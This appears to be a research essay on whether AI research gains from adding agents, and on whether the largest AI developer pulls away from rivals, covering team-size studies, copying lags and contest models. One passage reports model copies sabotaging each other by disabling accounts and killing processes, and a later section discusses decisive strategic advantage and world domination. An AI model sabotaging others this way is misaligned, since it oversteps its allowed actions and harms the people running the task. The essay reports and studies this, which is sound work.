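| At least as fast as research effort grows | Progress accelerates as the standard models predict |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort grows | Progress still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but does not keep accelerating |

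He thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so historical data provide little evidence about what happens when researchers are plentiful.

Trammell's argument gives good reason not to extrapolate a constant λ to millions of researchers, but in a real enterprise returns probably worsen gradually rather than reach a sudden limit. The limit also applies to each project separately, so an enterprise with more researchers than one project can absorb may still gain by starting others, though it would lose its advantage over a smaller rival on the original project.

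To measure the limit, Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much larger it can get with better coordination tools. METR (2026) measured how agents' progress on NanoGPT varied with the amount of money spent, not with the number of agents working at once.

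*AIRA_2* (2026) comes closer, reporting on AI research agents that worked for 72 hours in groups of one, two, four and eight. It fits a formula in which extra agents bring diminishing returns, but the formula was required to have that property whatever the data showed. Eight agents are also far too few to test a limit that may lie in the thousands.

### Human organisations and teams of copies

A large firm has to pay for communication and supervision. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Managers can reduce the number of conversations, but they have to be paid, and some information is lost when it passes through them. Employees also have their own interests, and may compete for promotion, hide bad results or leave to found a rival.

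Copies of an AI model avoid some of these problems. A new copy starts with everything the model learnt in training, and can read the team's code and experiment logs without first needing years of education. Trammell also points out that copies presumably won't leave to start competitors, and according to some growth models this would speed up progress greatly. He expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together when AIs replace humans.

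But copies don't automatically know what other copies have learnt since they started. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, but each agent also had information that pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other Claude models between 17 and 36 per cent. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time.

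Copies can also have conflicting interests if people give them conflicting instructions. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, but didn't tell them about one another. The copies sabotaged one another by disabling accounts and killing competing processes. Newer models handled this better, and 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

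Identical copies are also likely to have the same idea at the same time. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. *Stateless Language Agents* describes a more wasteful case, in which two agents independently chose the same next step in rewriting a program and noticed only afterwards. One of them then posted a note claiming its next task, but the agents still duplicated work, because a claim helps only if the others read it in time.

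#### How many independent opinions a team has

If agents tend to give the same answers, a team contains fewer independent opinions than it has members. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula from survey statistics:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents, ρ is the correlation between their answers, and N_eff is the equivalent number of independent agents. If ρ is 0.5, 30 agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and no team can be equivalent to more than 2.

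One study tested teams of up to 30 small models on difficult mathematics and science questions. When every agent saw all the others' answers and could revise its own, even the largest teams were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.8 independent agents. On one mathematics test, 30 agents that didn't see one another's answers were equivalent to about 6 independent agents.

A low number isn't always bad, because agents that all find the right answer also count as one. But it does mean extra agents are unlikely to catch a shared mistake. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different families raised the limit. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) likewise found that smaller mixed teams could match 16 identical agents.

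An enterprise that relies on one model may therefore gain less from adding agents than several rivals with different models would from pooling their work. A large enterprise could reduce this disadvantage by training several models. Trammell thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

### Experiments on team size

Researchers have found very different results for different kinds of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of task, model and team structure. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so a team that did equally well had divided the work without loss, and could finish sooner because its members worked at the same time.

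| Task | Worst team compared with a single agent | Best team compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because they can examine different sources at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent can make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. One team had separate agents research the recipe, check the materials and craft the wall, although only the crafting was necessary. Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time.

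Kim and colleagues held the total budget fixed, so their results show how well a team can divide work rather than how much a larger budget would add. Most studies that increased the number of agents found little or no gain beyond the first few agents. In *OSC* (2025), a team's success rate on an instruction-following test rose from 72.3 per cent with two agents to 81.4 per cent with six, then fell to 77.5 per cent with ten. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) covers several studies in which performance peaked at three or four agents. It also describes a system of more than a thousand agents whose performance grew logarithmically, so each doubling of the team added about the same amount.

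Results on open-ended research are just as mixed. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four agents working in parallel beat one by 21 per cent on a programming problem, but did no better than one at improving the training of a small language model. SkyPilot's agent made rapid progress on similar work when it ran 16 experiments at once, perhaps because a single planner is less likely to repeat an experiment.

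Good organisation can make a large difference. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares ways of organising agents that write faster programs for AI chips. Agents that shared their findings and had specialised roles produced programs that ran in 2 to 28 per cent less time than those of agents working independently, and in 1 to 34 per cent less time than those of agents that shared findings but had no roles. Since no gain over independent agents exceeded 28 per cent, the 34 per cent gain means that sharing without roles produced slower programs than working independently in at least one case.

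Sharing can spread mistakes as well as good ideas. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a public contest to train small language models in which agents sometimes copied high-scoring entries that broke the rules and continued with the same invalid approach.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that newer models can work in larger teams. The company had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game for 12 hours. As the groups grew, the share of proposed code changes that older models completed fell sharply, because the changes conflicted. Newer models completed most of theirs, mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 completed most of its changes while working closely on shared files. All the games were bad, so the experiments measured coordination rather than useful output.

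A larger effort is much easier to use all at once when the problem splits into independent parts. Anthropic also set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and they kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. In the parts of the code searched both by these agents and by agents working entirely alone, the two groups found about as many flaws per unit of text generated.

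### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI showed in September 2026 that a very large group of agents can succeed on a single hard problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, a question open for about 90 years. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

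To limit duplication, OpenAI gave groups different versions of the problem, with some trying to prove that the breakdown could happen and others that it couldn't. It also encouraged them to try different approaches. Later it used its Codex tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on. The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or only about one for every 18 of the roughly 50 million pairs they could form.

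This shows that a developer can use a research effort far larger than the teams in most experiments. It doesn't measure the return to size, because OpenAI didn't report a run with a smaller group on the same problem under the same conditions. If 1,000 agents would have needed 880 hours, λ would be 1. If they would have needed 278 hours, λ would be 0.5, and if they would also have finished in 88 hours, the other 9,000 agents added nothing. A smaller group might also never have found the proof.

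OpenAI did solve a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, with nearly 100 agents in about 50 hours. But that problem was easier, and OpenAI gave its solution to the Navier–Stokes agents as a starting point. It also moved agents over from other problems and switched to a better version of the model during the work, so both the number and the quality of the agents changed.

Anthropic's two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem come closer to the comparison we need. Dozens of agents wrote the first in 11 days, and a team of 1,000 agents wrote the second in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast. But the larger team used a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof. It also generated only a third as much text, so it had less work to do.

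## Whether the largest AI enterprise pulls away from the rest

A small enterprise and a large one can both use automated researchers to improve their software, but the large one starts with more of them because it has more compute. Whether the large one pulls away depends on how fast research gets harder and how soon the small one can copy its discoveries.

### Two enterprises that share no ideas

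Suppose two enterprises have fully automated their research and start with equally good software. One has s times the compute of the other, neither ever buys more chips, and neither learns from the other. Each enterprise's research effort is R = A·Z, where A is its software level and Z is its compute.

Suppose s is 2 and the return to research, r, is 0.5. With twice the compute, the larger enterprise does twice as much research, which eventually makes its software 2^0.5 times as good as its rival's. The better software lets it do a further 2^0.5 times as much research, which improves the software by another factor of 2^0.25, then 2^0.125, and so on. The exponents 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … add up to 1, so the larger enterprise's software ends up twice as good.

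For any r below one, the exponents r + r² + r³ + … add up to r/(1−r), and the lead settles at s^(r/(1−r)). The equation given earlier for fully automated research leads to the same answer. With Z for compute, it is:

dA/dt = δ Z^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Integrating gives

A^(β−λ) = A₀^(β−λ) + (β−λ) δ Z^λ t

where A₀ is the starting level. After enough time the starting level hardly matters, and A^(β−λ) is proportional to Z^λ t. Multiplying Z by s therefore multiplies A by s^(λ/(β−λ)), which equals s^(r/(1−r)). This is a calculation from the standard equation, not a published finding.

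The table shows how many times better the larger enterprise's software is when it has twice the compute of the smaller one. It assumes λ is 1 and the smaller enterprise's software initially improves at a rate of threefold a year.

| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
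| 0.75 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 243 | 59,049 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 4.6 | 177 | – | – | No limit |

When r is one, each enterprise improves at a constant percentage rate, but the larger one's rate is twice as high, so its lead grows without limit. When r is above one, both accelerate, the larger one first. In the last row, the equation has the larger enterprise's software reaching infinity in under three years and the smaller one's in about five and a half. Infinite progress can't happen, but the larger enterprise would be far ahead by the time something else slowed it down.

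When r is just below one, a small change in r changes the lead greatly. If r is 0.9, the lead eventually reaches 512, but it is only about 50 after ten years. Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of one, so we can't use this model to predict whether twice the compute would bring a modest lead or an enormous one.

If output is proportional to software multiplied by compute, the larger enterprise eventually produces 2^(1/(1−r)) times as much as its rival. That is 4 times as much if r is 0.5, and 16 times if r is 0.75. If r is 0.31, the whole-economy value, it is 2.7 times. The earlier figure of 2.48 was for enterprises whose better technology did not supply more researchers.

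A head start matters less than size when r is below one. Suppose two enterprises have equal compute, but one starts with software twice as good. If r is 0.5 and the starting rate is the same for the one behind, the leader's advantage falls to 15 per cent after five years and keeps shrinking, because the leader has reached harder problems. If r is one, the leader's software stays twice as good, and if r is above one, the leader pulls away even though it is no larger.

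If the larger enterprise spends its extra income on chips, s rises over time, and the lead can keep growing even when r is below one.

### When the smaller enterprise can copy

If the smaller enterprise can copy each idea after a fixed delay, the larger one's lead can't exceed the progress it makes in that time. At the threefold yearly gain in software efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues assume, a three-month delay limits the lead to a factor of 3^(3/12), or about 1.3, and a six-month delay limits it to about 1.7.

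| How fast the leader's software improves | Lead with a three-month delay | Lead with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold a year | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Threefold every five weeks (ten times the pace in the first row) | 16 | 243 |

Copying therefore limits the leader's advantage only while progress is fairly slow. If r is below one and compute is fixed, progress slows and the lead shrinks towards zero. If r is above one, progress speeds up and the lead grows, even if rivals copy as quickly as before. The advantage then goes to the enterprise that reaches accelerating progress first, which need not be the largest.

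The delay is unlikely to fall to zero. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out, a developer that immediately knew how to reproduce a rival's model would still have to train its own, which might take three months. If progress were ten times faster, that wait alone would put the developer 16 times behind. But the leader also has to train each new model, so progress could hardly become that fast unless training took less time for everyone.

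### How far behind the followers are

The best public evidence on copying comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Its score was level with that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which put it 93 days behind closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

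Other measurements give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its own capabilities index for the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in October 2026 was six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

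The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, which would make followers look closer to the leader than they are.

These lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which can be much less than the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it came out in July, but that Chinese developers would take 9 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

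That forecast may have been too pessimistic. By early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's scale, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview. But Raschka uses a different scale, and scaling01 thinks a related index from the same firm favours Chinese models.

#### What a four-month lag is worth

On Epoch AI's index, the average lag of four months equalled a gap of 8 points. Each doubling of training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so a follower would have needed about 3.4 times as much compute, or software 3.4 times as efficient, to close the gap. If software efficiency triples each year, four months of progress would account for only a 1.4-fold difference. Much of the rest probably comes from leading developers also using more compute for each new model.

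Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. A rival that stayed four months behind the leader throughout would therefore trail by almost twice as many points in the later period as in the earlier one.

Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the leader's advantage could be larger. Open-weight developers also aren't always small. Amazon could afford far more compute than most of its rivals, so its lag is due to its choices as well as its resources.

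#### Whether followers rely on the leaders' ideas

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. If two enterprises shared no ideas and each quadrupled its compute every year, one with a tenth of the other's compute would be about 20 months behind, because compute takes that long to grow tenfold at that rate. But Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 trailed by only six to seven months in cybersecurity.

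The comparison is rough because part of Anthropic's compute serves customers and Zhipu may not have expanded at the same rate. But the difference is large enough to suggest that followers get a good deal of their progress from the leaders.

Epoch AI considers three ways in which a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might keep up. One is to discover better methods of its own, but the leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

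A follower could also reproduce the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through a problem before answering, several other developers had built their own. But the leaders can copy their followers too, especially when the followers publish their models' weights.

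The most promising route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97 per cent. But it scored 34 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 72 per cent, having picked up much less of R1's broader ability.

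Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less. A leader could make distillation less effective by keeping its best models for internal use or for selected customers. If those models sped up the leader's own research, the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

### Whether progress helps the larger developer more

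Cheaper training helps small developers do what only large ones could before. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect. But someone who spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a much better program than the same money bought in 2017, which they call the performance effect.

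If every developer can use the same improvements, the largest will usually reach each new capability first, and others will follow as costs fall. The largest developer's monopoly on each capability is therefore temporary.

This pattern ends when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, for example. A developer with a thousand times the compute can hardly do better, so smaller developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may keep its customers even then, because it has built its models into products that people already use.

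The gap between the largest AI developers and the rest may widen, because the largest have increased their spending fastest and have become more secretive. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2's design in 2019, but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

#### The case for shrinking gaps

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a leader's advantage will eventually shrink even if its spending grows much faster than everyone else's. They start from a formula for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

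L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the compute used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Each tenfold increase in C cuts the avoidable part of the loss by 30 per cent, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

In one model, two developers start with $1,000 each. The leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, while the smaller developer never spends more than $1,000. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The gap in loss between them peaks after about three years and then closes, because the smaller developer is still making large gains when the leader has few left to make.

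This depends on both developers gaining equally from better algorithms, which later work by the same three researchers and several colleagues puts in doubt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one.

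When Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, anyone could read about it, but developers with more compute gained more from it. Most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more at larger scales. At a very small scale, training may have become only about 20 times as efficient. Their experiments used small models, so their estimates for larger ones are extrapolations.

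The last column of the table shows the results of the *Meek Models* formula using the yearly gains listed earlier (1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest).

| Years | Leader's spending | Gap in loss, equal gains from algorithms | Gap in loss, larger gains for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 0.15 |

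The gap still closes eventually, but much more slowly. After 15 years it is more than four times as large as it would be with equal gains.

#### Whether a small gap in loss is a small gap in ability

The result also depends on measuring the gap as a difference rather than a ratio. With equal gains, the leader's avoidable loss is just over half the small developer's after three years and a seventh of it after ten, so the ratio between them grows even though the difference shrinks.

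Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. If a task has 500 steps that must all be right, the first model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time and the second 61 per cent. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson likewise find that large developers keep their advantage for longer when a task requires several correct answers.

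They acknowledge two other limits. First, their formula describes models that learn to predict human text, but developers increasingly train models by trial and error on new problems, where the returns to compute may differ. Second, a small difference in skill can decide a direct contest.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. On one test of general knowledge and reasoning, models in a fixed low price range moved much closer to the best models overall. For models of a fixed size, the data were inconclusive, and the gap may have stayed the same or widened. A small developer can therefore expect to offer recently rare abilities cheaply, but it can't count on matching the leader on the hardest work.

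### Whether more output means more power

An enterprise that produces more doesn't necessarily earn more. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the AI market, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build one. The high valuations of the leading developers make sense only in the future where models stay distinct and expensive to build. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four.

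A single enterprise that got far enough ahead might not need customers or profit to gain power over its rivals. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this possibility in 2008.

Yudkowsky thought that one project could overtake the rest of the world. An AI that could improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next. It might go from modest ability to far surpassing its makers in weeks or less, before anyone could copy it. He pointed out that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and built in much the same way, yet people can do vastly more.

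Hanson also expected growth to speed up, but thought that many projects would share in it. In his view, intelligence depends mostly on many separate pieces of knowledge rather than a few deep insights, so a project that tried to produce everything itself would lose to those that traded with others. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse in the 1960s and hoped to use better tools to build even better ones. Others adopted Engelbart's ideas, and the team never came close to outgrowing the rest of the industry.

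Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools made people more productive but not more intelligent, so the feedback was too weak to test the theory. This is a fair reply. He and Hanson disagree about the two quantities in the calculations above. Yudkowsky expects the equivalent of an r well above one and little time for copying, while Hanson expects ideas to spread before any project gets far ahead. The lags measured so far support Hanson, but they come from a period when people still did much of the research.

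#### How long the leader needs

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a project gets one depends on how its lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days, a rival three months behind won't have started it when the leader finishes. If it takes decades, a three-month lead makes little difference, and several projects will probably go through the transition together.

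With followers three to seven months behind, the leader could probably complete the transition alone only if it took months rather than years. The leader might also choose not to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to conquer the world.

A country could gain power through economic growth alone, without conquest. In 2025, Forethought, a research group whose members include Davidson and MacAskill, considered whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world until it produced nearly all of the world's output. Its researchers thought this plausible if AI makes economic growth keep accelerating, because the same lead in time would then produce an ever larger gap in output.

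Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output and AI raises its growth to 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. The country would produce 99 per cent of world output after about 24 years. But if the rest of the world copied its methods after five years and then grew just as fast, the country's share would level off at about 52 per cent. If growth kept accelerating after that, the same five-year delay could still leave the rest of the world far behind.

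#### What extra output adds in a contest

Economists often describe conflicts with a formula usually credited to Gordon Tullock. If two sides put outputs Y₁ and Y₂ into a contest, the first side wins with probability

Y₁^m / (Y₁^m + Y₂^m)

where m measures how strongly the result depends on the difference in output. If m is 1, a side with twice its rival's output wins 67 per cent of the time. Increasing returns might raise its output to 2.48 times its rival's, but its chance of winning would rise only to 71 per cent.

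| Leader's output compared with its rival's | Chance of winning if m is 1 | Chance of winning if m is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 2.48 | 71% | 94% |
| 4 | 80% | 98% |
| 16 | 94% | Over 99.9% |

The last two rows give the leads in output from the two-enterprise model for r = 0.5 and r = 0.75. Most of the leader's chance of winning comes from starting with twice the resources, unless r is close to one or higher.

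The value of m matters as much as the lead. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can bring most of the profit. If m were 20, a side with 5 per cent more output than its rival would win 73 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured m for contests between AI enterprises, and it probably differs greatly between, say, selling software and attacking a rival's computers.

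Rivals can also combine. Suppose a leader with 2.48 units of output faces two enterprises that each have half its resources and produce one unit. If m is 1 and they combine without sharing their ideas, the leader's chance of winning falls from 71 to 55 per cent. If they have also pooled their research for long enough, they produce 2.48 units together, and the contest is even.
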